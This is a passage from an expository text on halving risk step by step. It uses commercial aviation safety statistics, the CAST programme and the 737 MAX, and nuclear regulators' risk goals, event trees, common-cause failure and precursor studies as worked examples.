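Hellman's programme of repeated halving is still only a proposal. In commercial aviation something like it has already happened, over half a century and with enough flights to measure. Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tracks the chance that an airline passenger who boards a flight will die in an accident or an attack. He and Jan Reig Torra published an update in 2024, and MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, gives the whole series:

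| Period | One death per | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings | |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk fell 39-fold from the first period to the last, which is 5.3 halvings. The midpoints of the two periods are about 47 years apart, so the risk halved about every nine years. At that pace, a thousand-fold reduction, the size of the gap in Hellman's argument, would take about 90 years.

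The percentage rate of improvement hasn't slowed, but the absolute gains have shrunk. At four billion boardings a year, roughly the traffic of 2018, the first improvement in the table would save about 6,000 lives a year and the last about 200.

### What the series counts

The worldwide figure is an average over airlines with very different risks. Barnett and Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record. In each of the two safer groups, about one passenger died per 80 million boardings in 2018–22. In the third group, the risk was 36.5 times that of the safest group, or about one death per 2 million boardings, which was the worldwide risk around 2000. The third group's risk also roughly halved, but the group is not catching up with the other two.

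In the two safer groups together, 153 passengers died in those five years, 123 of them on a single China Eastern flight in 2022. Without that crash, the rate would have been about one death per 400 million boardings, which is more than two halvings lower.

The trend also depends on the measure. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), an audit for the US Congress, found that the fatal accident rate of large American airlines had stayed fairly steady for three decades, at one or fewer per million departures. Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* reports that the worldwide rate at which accidents destroyed aircraft had been flat for ten years, at about 1.4 per million flights. Yet Barnett's measure, deaths per boarding, improved by a factor of 1.7 between 1978–87 and 1988–97. Barnett doesn't try to explain the trend, but deaths per boarding can fall while the crash rate stays the same, for instance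 if more people survive crashes or if traffic grows fastest on the safer airlines.

His series also leaves out deaths that resulted from passengers catching Covid-19 on aircraft. Barnett and Torra estimate separately that there were about 4,760 such deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, mostly among people whom passengers infected afterwards. That is more than three times the maximum possible number of crash deaths in all of 2018–22.

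### An 80% cut in ten years

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. An 80% cut is 2.3 halvings, so the goal required more than twice the long-run pace of Barnett's series.

The commission started from the growth of traffic. If the number of flights doubles, the risk per flight must halve just to keep the number of crashes constant. GAO calculated that at an unchanged accident rate, fatal accidents would rise from six a year in the mid-1990s to nine a year by 2007. A second commission concluded that the public would find such a frequency wholly unacceptable. The target was therefore based on how many crashes a year people would tolerate, and nobody had worked out an acceptable risk per flight.

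Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue the goal. Robert Matthews, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analyst who took part, described its method in AeroSafety World (2007).

CAST began with every accident on American airlines from 1987 to 1996 that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, and assigned each to a single type. The types that killed the most people were loss of control in flight, accidents on approach and landing, and "controlled flight into terrain", in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground.

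A separate team of analysts then studied each type of accident in turn. The first team examined ten well-documented terrain crashes from several countries. For each crash, the analysts wrote out the sequence of events, looked for everything that someone had done wrong or failed to do, and proposed measures that might have prevented the crash. They proposed 106 measures in all and scored each for effectiveness. The team on approach and landing found 192 measures, and the team on loss of control found 292. A second set of teams rejected measures that were technically impossible, too expensive, too slow, unworkable in daily operations, dependent on a long rule-making process or unacceptable to the public.

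To compare the remaining safety measures, CAST set up a permanent group of data analysts. They estimated how much each measure would have reduced the risk of each accident in the set. A measure's value is the sum of those reductions, weighted by the severity of each accident.

Many of the proposals overlapped. For example, a cockpit alarm and a training course may both be aimed at the same crash. CAST dealt with some of the overlap by combining the terrain and landing teams, dropping the weaker proposals and consolidating the strongest landing measures into five projects, which joined eight from the terrain team. Scoring the measures accident by accident also makes overlap visible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were two equally severe accidents, a terrain crash and a loss of control. An alarm would have removed 90% of the risk of the first and none of the second. A training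 course would have removed 80% of the first and 10% of the second. Each measure alone would have removed 45% of the total risk. Adding them gives 90%, and applying the product rule to the totals gives about 70%. Taken one accident at a time, the two measures leave 2% of the risk of the terrain crash and 90% of the risk of the loss of control, so together they remove only 54% of the total.

CAST chose its portfolio by comparing risk reduction with cost. It estimated that its plan would cost $540 million over thirteen years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. Duke (2003), in *Safer Skies Position Report*, notes that the highest-scoring defences against loss of control were a display of the aircraft's vertical path and "envelope protection", which keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle. Both were too expensive to fit to existing aircraft, so passengers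 would get them only as airlines bought newly designed ones. This helps to explain why halving the risk takes about a decade even when engineers know how to reduce it.

Checking the results was the weakest part at first. GAO pointed out that fatal accidents are too rare to show whether any one measure works, so evaluating each measure requires counting some more frequent event. By 2000, five teams across the wider government initiative had begun to put measures into effect, but only the team working on engines that break apart in flight had such an event to count.

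### How much did the programme achieve?

AeroSafety World reports that risk had fallen 73% by 2007, just short of the goal. But Duke had given the same figure four years earlier, as the reduction predicted from 48 measures once they were complete. The figure is the sum of the analysts' scores, so it would have been the same even if the measures had worked badly.

Duke also counted actual accidents. American airlines had 5.3 fatal accidents a year in 1994–96 and fewer than two a year over the next five years, so by that count they had met the ten-year goal in half the time. But a simple count gives an accident that kills one person the same weight as the loss of a full jet, and five of the ten accidents on his list killed one person each. Three of those five people were struck by propellers.

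FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports the best of the three figures, an 83% fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008, or about 2.6 halvings. Some of that fall would surely have happened without the programme. If American airlines had followed the worldwide trend, their risk would have halved over the decade, and the programme would account for a further cut of about two thirds in the remaining risk. If the American rate would otherwise have stayed flat, as it had for thirty years according to GAO, the programme would account for nearly all of the fall.

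CAST may deserve less credit than this. The government set the goal after an unusually bad run of crashes, and crash rates tend to fall after a bad run even if nobody intervenes. The FAA also attributes part of the decline to new aircraft and regulations. Airlines had started to install improved terrain alarms, among the most important measures on CAST's list, before the team recommended them or the FAA required them. Other countries copied many of the measures, so there was no comparable group of airlines that went without them. CAST probably sped up the decline, but nobody can say by how much.

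### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

CAST worked backwards from crashes. Regulators also need a standard for aircraft that haven't flown yet. They require that any failure condition that would destroy the aircraft should occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. (A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever combination of faults produces it.)

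The guidance that accompanies the European rule explains where the number came from:

1. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours. A new design should do no worse.
3. An airliner was assumed to have about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic.
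4. Sharing the allowance equally among them gives each one in a billion.

This is a rough risk budget, and the guidance itself describes the figure of a hundred as arbitrary. The budget lets engineers working on the rudder check their own part without waiting for everyone else's analysis. But if a design had a thousand such conditions, each at its limit, the aircraft's risk would be ten times the allowed total even though every part had passed.

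The budget was based on the past accident rate, so it initially required new aircraft to be no less safe than old ones. Flying has since become much safer. Assuming an average flight of two hours, the world's airlines flew about 80 million hours in 2024, over 40.6 million flights. At one accident per ten million hours, the budget would allow eight serious accidents a year from system failures alone. Airlines had seven fatal accidents that year from all causes.

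No test programme could run long enough to demonstrate such a low rate, as the section on redundant software explains, so manufacturers calculate it instead. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is well within the limit. Regulators also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

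### The Boeing 737 MAX

The rules require more reliability where a failure would be more severe, so engineers must first judge how severe each failure would be. A "catastrophic" failure may happen at most once in a billion flight hours, and a "major" one, which makes the flight harder but which the crew can handle, at most once in 100,000. If engineers wrongly rate a catastrophic failure as major, the rules allow it to happen 10,000 times more often than they should.

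Boeing made this mistake with the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Its larger engines affected how the aircraft handled at steep angles, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that if the software acted on a false reading, pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. It therefore rated the failure as "major" in normal flight, and a single sensor was sufficient for that rating.

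If a failure happens once in 100,000 flight hours, crews must recover from it in all but one case in 10,000 to keep the resulting crashes to one in a billion hours. MCAS is known to have misfired on three airline flights. One crew saved the aircraft, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The other two flights, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, crashed and killed 346 people. The MAX fleet had flown roughly one to two million hours by then, so the rate was about one crash per million hours. That is a thousand times the limit for one failure condition and ten times the allowance for all of an aircraft's systems.

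The pilots' response was also far from independent of the fault. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crews had several alarms to interpret while the nose kept dropping. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing in 2019 for testing pilots' reactions without those alerts. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic.

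After the first crash, the FAA applied the method it uses for problems that appear in service. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes this method as a basis for deciding whether an aircraft is unsafe and how to correct it. The FAA estimated that the fault could cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and sent airlines instructions on how pilots should respond. It was still relying on pilots to counter the fault, the same barrier that had failed in the first crash, and the second crash came less than five months later. The repaired software compares two sensors, switches itself off if they disagree, and can't push the nose down repeatedly.

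### What a few crashes can show

The world's airlines had one fatal accident in 2023 and seven in 2024, against a five-year average of five, according to their trade association, IATA (2025). If the true average is five a year, chance alone will produce seven or more in about one year in four, so 2024 was ordinary. It will produce one or none in about one year in 25, so 2023 was lucky.

IATA calculates a "fatality risk" in which a crash that kills half the people on board counts half as much as one that kills everyone. In IATA's *Safety Report* (2025), this risk fell from 0.11 per million flights in 2022 to 0.03 in 2023, then rose to 0.06 in 2024. Safety can't have improved almost four-fold in one year and then halved in the next. Deaths also vary widely, from 12 in 2017 to 473 in 2018, according to the MIT News report on Barnett's previous study. Because single years vary this much, Barnett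 prefers to compare whole decades.

Several deadly crashes followed. In August 2024 a Voepass flight crashed in Brazil, and in December a Jeju Air jet overran a runway in South Korea. On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and three on the helicopter. It was the first crash of an American passenger airliner since 2009 to kill more than two people. On 12 June, Air India flight 171 crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The preliminary Indian report found that the switches controlling fuel to both engines had moved to "cutoff" just after take-off, but didn't establish why.

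All four crashes involved airlines in Barnett's two safer groups. They killed about 520 passengers, more than three times the groups' total for 2018–22. Even if the groups' traffic in 2023–27 is a third higher than in 2018–22, which included the pandemic, and there are no further deaths, their death rate will be about one per 31 million boardings, up from one per 80 million.

That looks like the end of the trend, but the evidence amounts to four events rather than 520. Four crashes are consistent with an underlying average of between one and ten over the same period. Their circumstances had little in common, so there is no sign of a single new cause. Figures for the whole of 2025 are mixed. According to headlines from the Flight Safety Foundation, the UN's civil aviation agency counted fewer accidents than in 2024 but more deaths, while IATA reported small improvements. It will take until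 the 2030s to find out whether the halving has continued.

Confirming that risk has halved takes even longer for a single country. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)'s *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* lists 65 accidents on American airlines in 23 years, together equivalent to the loss of 13.9 full aircraft. If that is the normal rate, it would take about eighteen years to be reasonably sure that the rate had halved. CAST's next goal was to halve fatality risk between 2010 and 2025, a period of only fifteen years. American airlines had hardly any passenger deaths in that period until the Washington collision in 2025.

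### Why aviation learns quickly

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) no longer has to wait for crashes to identify hazards. One of its planning charts marks a hazard as worth studying once it is likely to cause about one accident in twenty years. No one could observe that rate directly in time to act on it, so the team has to infer it from smaller events.

Aviation has many accidents and incidents that kill no one but still reveal hazards. American airlines had 240 accidents from 1998 to 2002, by Duke's count, and only about one in 27 was fatal. In the rest, investigators could interview the crew. They can also learn from incidents, which are less serious than accidents. An FAA programme collects safety data from operators that account for 99% of American airline flights, and pilots, mechanics and controllers can report their own honest mistakes without punishment. In one case the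 FAA describes, a crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it. Investigators learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and dealt with the hazard before it could mislead another crew.

The same data can show that a safety measure is becoming less effective. Terrain alarms had nearly eliminated one of the worst types of crash, but reports showed that they sometimes sounded when nothing was wrong and that pilots were learning to ignore them. CAST identified what caused the false alarms and introduced two further measures, after which pilots reported fewer false alarms. Crash records would have shown the problem only after a pilot had ignored a real warning and crashed.

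It also helps that airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft by similar procedures, so a lesson from one accident applies almost everywhere. Even the worst crash leaves the industry able to correct the fault. Nuclear deterrence has neither advantage. The Cuban missile crisis involved leaders and weapons that no longer exist, so its lessons are harder to apply today, and a full-scale war might leave no one to investigate it.

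Warnings reduce risk only if someone acts on them. After the Washington collision, the National Transportation Safety Board reviewed existing records for the airport from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter had come within about a nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet between them in height. In 85 cases, they were within 1,500 feet of each other and less than 200 feet apart in height. Ten years before the collision, Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) had reported risk analysts' warning that near misses "may masquerade as success". Each of the 15,214 encounters ended safely, and it was easy to take that as evidence that the route was safe.

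## Nuclear reactors: safety goals and the counting of small changes

Aviation regulators can measure progress by counting crashes, but reactors have had very few serious accidents. Nuclear regulators therefore had to decide how rare such accidents should be, and then calculate whether each plant was safe enough. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, which engineers call *core damage*. People nearby are in danger if radioactive material then escapes the containment, the strong, sealed building around the reactor.

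### How the US regulator chose its goals

In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from reactors and left regulators to decide what that meant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the job in the 1970s. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes several early attempts to replace the phrase with a number. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, proposed that an accident as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.)

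After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission urged NRC to explain how safe a reactor had to be. The advisory committee drafted trial goals in 1980, and after public comment and a two-year evaluation NRC settled on two numerical goals in 1986:

- For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
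- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

In current guidance for new reactor types, these become about 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for cancer.

The NRC set this target by comparison, and the choice of 0.1% was a judgement. The NRC thought 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about living there. Many in the industry had argued for 1%, which would have allowed ten times the risk, a difference of more than three halvings.

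Both goals limit the risk to the average person living near a reactor, so a reactor beside a city can meet them as easily as one in open country. Neither goal covers the loss of land and homes. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused no prompt deaths from radiation, but more than 150,000 people had to leave the area. NRC staff had raised the problem of contaminated land in 1997, citing the Chernobyl accident. After Fukushima, most of the advisory committee wanted to explore changing the framework. In 2013 NRC chose to update its guidance on costs and benefits instead.

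To use the goals, engineers would have to calculate how radiation spreads and how many people it kills, which is the least certain part of the analysis. The NRC therefore uses two simpler limits: core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. In a large early release, radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to leave.

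The release limit comes from the goal for prompt deaths. A release every 100,000 years meets that goal if it kills no more than 5% of the people within a mile, since 0.00001 × 0.05 is 5 in 10 million. The core damage limit has a looser basis. An industry group had proposed the same core damage figure in 1981 so that accidents like Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades across all the reactors it expected. The advisory committee also doubted that anyone could confidently show that meltdowns were much rarer, given the risk of earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures.

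The 1986 policy also suggested a simpler guideline, that any "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff tried to define "large" but gave up in 1993, after finding that every definition made the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent.

The NRC uses the goals to judge its regulations as a whole. A plant that misses them can still have a valid licence, because the legal test remains "adequate protection".

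### The British scheme

Britain's regulators use two numerical risk levels, and operators have a duty to keep reducing any risk that falls between them. The scheme grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, and the Health and Safety Executive set it out for all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Annual risk of death to a member of the public | Status |
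|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Tolerable, if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

For workers the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, on the ground that they accept the risk and get paid for it.

In the middle band, an operator has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the risk it removes. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. Nobody has fixed what counts as gross, but at the Sizewell inquiry the Health and Safety Executive suggested that costs could be up to twice the benefits where the public's risk is low and up to ten times where it is high. If a new valve would avert harm worth £1 million, the operator of a high-risk plant might have to spend up to £10 million on it.

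The two ends of the middle band are a factor of 100 apart, or nearly seven halvings. An operator might stop after two halvings if the next is too expensive, then have to resume when technology makes it cheaper. This suits a staged programme, because nobody has to know in advance how far the risk can fall. But two plants can both comply at very different levels of risk, and the public can't tell from the rule what the final risk will be. A target based entirely on costs and benefits, like the Dutch one in the next section, does at least specify a number.

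### Lower frequencies for worse accidents

Regulators set stricter limits for deadlier accidents by drawing a line on a chart of frequency against consequence. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, drew such a line for reactors, measuring consequence by the amount of radioactive iodine released. The permitted frequency fell about thirty-fold for each tenfold increase in the release, a steeper drop than simple proportion would give.

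British regulators still use lines of this kind. The Health and Safety Executive treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. For nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 100 or more, including later deaths from cancer, and an objective of 1 in 10 million. If the general standard is scaled in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, it allows 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 or more deaths, which is ten times the nuclear limit.

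The American advisory committee's 1980 draft included a mild version. It raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths at once counted as nearly 4,000. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then have to be about 250 times rarer than one that killed ten, compared with 100 times under simple proportion. NRC left this out of the final goals. It has since brought back a frequency–consequence line in its guidance for new reactor types, but cautions that the line is not a regulatory limit.

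### From a stopped pump to a damaged core

Analysts use *event trees* to estimate how often a reactor's core will be damaged. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. The first full study of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, estimated about one core meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years.

Suppose the main pumps that supply cooling water stop once a year. The reactor should then shut down automatically, and two backup pumps should start. If neither pump starts, the operators can still force water directly into the reactor. If the reactor doesn't shut down, they can inject boron to stop the chain reaction. The probabilities are invented for illustration. Automatic shutdown fails one time in 100,000. Each backup pump fails one time in 1,000, so both fail one time in a million if their failures are independent. The operators fail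 one time in ten in either emergency.

| What happens after the main pumps stop | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown works and a backup pump starts | Nearly every time | About 1 | Safe |
| Shutdown works, both backups fail, operators succeed | 1 × 0.000001 × 0.9 | 9 in 10 million | Safe |
| Shutdown works, both backups fail, operators fail | 1 × 0.000001 × 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | Core damage |
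| Shutdown fails, operators succeed | 1 × 0.00001 × 0.9 | 9 in a million | Safe |
| Shutdown fails, operators fail | 1 × 0.00001 × 0.1 | 1 in a million | Core damage |

The two damaging branches add up to 1.1 in a million a year, nearly all of it from a failed shutdown. To find the plant's total risk, analysts build similar trees for broken pipes, fires, floods, earthquakes and every other starting event they can think of, and add up the damaging branches.

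Each branch often needs a *fault tree* as well, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. The backup pumps might supply no water because the motors failed, someone had closed a valve, or the power was off. If the power failure also disabled the equipment the operators needed, their chance of failing on that branch would be close to 100%.

### Common-cause failure

The weak point in the example is the one in a million for the two backup pumps. They probably came from the same factory, and the same crew probably maintains them. In 1975 Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed a simple way to allow for this, the *beta-factor model*. If each pump fails with probability Q, a share β of its failures has a cause that disables all the pumps at once. The remaining failures are independent. For two pumps:

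probability that both fail = ((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

If Q is 1 in 1,000 and β is 5%, the independent part is 0.00095², or about 0.9 in a million. The shared part is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. Both pumps therefore fail about once in 20,000 demands, about fifty times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 5% |
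|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 19,600 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 20,000 |

Adding a third pump lowers the risk by less than 2%, whereas halving β would nearly halve the risk. Engineers try to lower β by using pumps of different designs, such as one electric and one steam-driven, and by putting them in separate rooms.

In the event tree, the branch where the backup pumps and then the operators fail rises from 1 in 10 million to about 5 in a million a year. This branch replaces the failed shutdown as the main danger, and the total frequency of core damage from this starting event rises to 6 in a million a year. That is 6% of the NRC's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the whole plant. In 1985 the advisory committee supported a rule of thumb that no single issue should use more than about 10% of any numerical objective, which amounts to a rough risk budget.

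The beta factor is hard to measure. If five of 100 recorded pump failures had shared causes, the true share could be from about 1.6% to 11%, and the estimated risk of both pumps failing varies almost in proportion. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every pump. If only half of the shared causes that disabled two pumps also disabled a third, adding a third pump would halve the risk. More detailed models allow for this but require even more data. Redundant software has the same problem, and a later section describes experiments that measured it.

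The shared causes of real failures can be mundane. At Three Mile Island, the emergency feedwater pumps started as intended, but someone had left the valves on both pipes closed, and no water got through for eight minutes. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned the cables of several safety systems. At Fukushima, a tsunami left only one of the site's emergency diesel generators able to supply power, and three reactors melted down.

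### Can an extra safeguard make things worse?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can increase risk. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, which partly melted in 1966 after a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety device broke loose and blocked the coolant. He adds that guards or inspectors may check less carefully when they know that others will check too, and that managers may use the added safety to run a system faster or harder.

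The strength of the argument depends on how much the extra safeguard reduces risk. In the pump example, the third pump prevents core damage only about once in 11 million years. If it causes core damage more often than that, say by starting a fire or by confusing the operators, the plant is safer without it. The second pump prevents core damage about once in 10,000 years, so it would have to cause core damage far more often than the third to do more harm than good.

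Sagan's point therefore applies mostly to the later steps of a long programme, where each new safeguard removes little risk and the harm it might do is hardest to rule out. He doesn't oppose redundancy in general. Defenders of redundancy, such as the political scientist Todd La Porte, have studied organisations like air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where people routinely catch one another's mistakes. Sagan's evidence consists of failures, which are easier to find than cases where a backup worked, so it can't show how often redundancy backfires. The failures are still a good reason to calculate a new safeguard's possible harm along with its benefit.

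### Counting small increases

Reactor operators often want to relax a requirement, for instance by testing a valve less often or keeping a pump out of service longer for repairs. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the current edition of Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how it judges such requests. The change must respect other regulations, preserve several layers of defence and leave adequate safety margins, and the operator must monitor the results. Any increase in risk must also be small:

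| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's approach |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

For large early releases, every figure is one-tenth as large. A change that clearly reduces the risk automatically passes this part of the test. The NRC calls the boundaries approximate and reviews a request more closely the nearer it comes to one.

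Small increases add up just as small reductions do. Suppose a plant starts at 5 in 100,000 a year, half the limit of 1 in 10,000, and its owner makes sixty changes that each add 9 in 10 million. Each change falls in the lowest band of the table, but together they take the plant past the limit. An owner could also split one large change into several small ones. NRC therefore expects its reviewers to track the cumulative effect of changes, and when a plant is close to the limits, it wants the owner to report the effect of earlier changes too.

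Owners may combine several changes in one request, but they can't offset a higher risk from a fairly common event with a lower risk from a rare one such as an earthquake. This makes sense because estimates for rare events are much less reliable, so the reduction might not be real.

NRC is especially concerned about changes that affect many similar parts at once, because they could make common-cause failures more likely. If less testing raised β for the two backup pumps from 5% to 10%, both would fail together almost twice as often, even if each pump stayed as reliable as before. NRC expects owners to introduce such changes gradually when the effects are uncertain.

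The guide is less strict than the draft described in NRC (1997), under which a plant above the core damage limit normally could not add any risk. NRC will now consider very small increases at such plants, although it says the focus should be on reducing risk if a plant is well above the limit.

The fixed thresholds also allow larger proportional increases in risk at safer plants. NRC says the calculated risks of new designs are at least ten times lower than those of existing reactors. For a design at 1 in 10 million a year, an increase of 9 in 10 million counts as very small, but it multiplies the risk by ten and cancels more than three halvings.

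### Comparing the calculations with the record

The world's power reactors have had three core damage accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years. These were Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, leaving aside a few partial meltdowns in early or unusual designs. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately gives about one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, but their meltdowns are weak evidence of independent failures because they shared a cause.

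If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, we would expect two accidents, and the chance of three or more would be about one in three. If it were 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 900. The lower rate is therefore very hard to believe as a worldwide average over the whole period, although operators often calculate risks between the two rates for existing plants.

That doesn't establish the risk of a particular reactor today, because Chernobyl's Soviet design had serious flaws and operators everywhere changed their training after Three Mile Island. The American record alone is too short to give a precise estimate. One accident in about 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with a rate anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year.

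Fukushima shows that a risk calculation can be wrong even when its figures for pumps and valves are good. Before 2011, Japanese risk assessments concentrated on failures inside the plant and didn't calculate the chance of core damage from a tsunami. The owner's engineers had estimated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but the plant's defences were still designed for less than 6 metres. The NRC calls the uncertainty from overlooked pathways like this one *completeness uncertainty*. It says analysts can't yet explicitly calculate some influences on risk, such as organisational performance.

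If each of the roughly 400 reactors in operation were exactly at the core damage limit, the world would have a core damage accident every 25 years on average. These reactors would have to run for about 750 years without such an accident before the record alone could show that the average risk per reactor was below 1 in 100,000 a year.

### Learning from accidents that stopped early

The NRC can't wait that long, so since 1979 its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has studied precursors of core damage. Analysts take what happened as given and use the plant's event trees to calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

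Suppose the main pumps in the earlier example stop, one backup pump fails, and the other cools the reactor normally. If the backup pumps fail independently, the second had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing too, and the operators would then have had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, so the chance of core damage was 1 in 10,000. With a beta factor of 5%, the first pump's failure raises the second's chance of failing to about 5%. The chance of core damage is then about 1 in 200, which makes the event a significant precursor. If investigators proved that the first pump had failed for a reason that couldn't affect the second, the chance would be 1 in 10,000 again.

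Adding up these probabilities for all plants and dividing by the reactor-years they ran gives a rough estimate of core damage frequency. The first report, in 1982, covered 1969–79 and gave an estimate of between 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year. The industry's safety institute argued that this estimate was far too high.

The trend in precursors is more useful than the level. If American plants had twelve precursors a year and the rate halved, the drop would be noticeable after three or four years of records. Detecting a similar improvement from core damage accidents alone would take many centuries. In its reports for the 2010s, NRC found that precursors were becoming less frequent. The last significant one it identified was discovered in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the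 pressure. NRC put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

A precursor helps only if someone passes on the lesson. In 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they noticed in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could be dangerous at another plant, but the warning didn't reach operators elsewhere. Eighteen months later the same sequence destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island.

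The programme also depends on the same event trees as the original risk calculation. If a danger is missing from the trees, an event that reveals it may receive a low score or none. Storm waves flooded the Blayais plant in France in 1999 and disabled some of its safety pumps, but this didn't lead the owner of the Fukushima plant to protect the plant's generators from flooding.

### US rule changes in 2025 and 2026

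In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of NRC's regulations to speed up reactor licensing. The 1986 goals were still unchanged when NRC published its history of them that August, but much of the regulatory system around them is changing.

In July 2026 NRC proposed to drop the rule that operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits, in favour of dose limits and a "graded approach". The rule is the nearest American equivalent of the British duty to keep reducing risk. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that NRC nevertheless kept the model behind the rule, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose with no safe threshold. If that model is right, reducing a dose already below the limit still prevents some cancers.

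The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the proposal would make the rules clearer without lowering safety standards, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that it would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. Nieh doesn't expect existing plants to change much, so the larger effect may be on how companies design new ones.

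Other changes put more weight on calculated risk. Part 53, an optional set of rules for new reactors that NRC approved in March 2026, makes probabilistic risk assessment central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and how to plan for emergencies. Applicants also propose their own measures of risk (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). That allows for designs in which "core damage" has no clear meaning, but it will make plants harder to compare. And new designs have the least operating experience to check the calculations against.

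A separate proposal for very small reactors relies less on probabilities. To qualify, a reactor must contain no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material and, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026), must keep the dose at the site boundary below 1 rem in an accident. The fuel limit restricts the damage even if the accident analysis is wrong.

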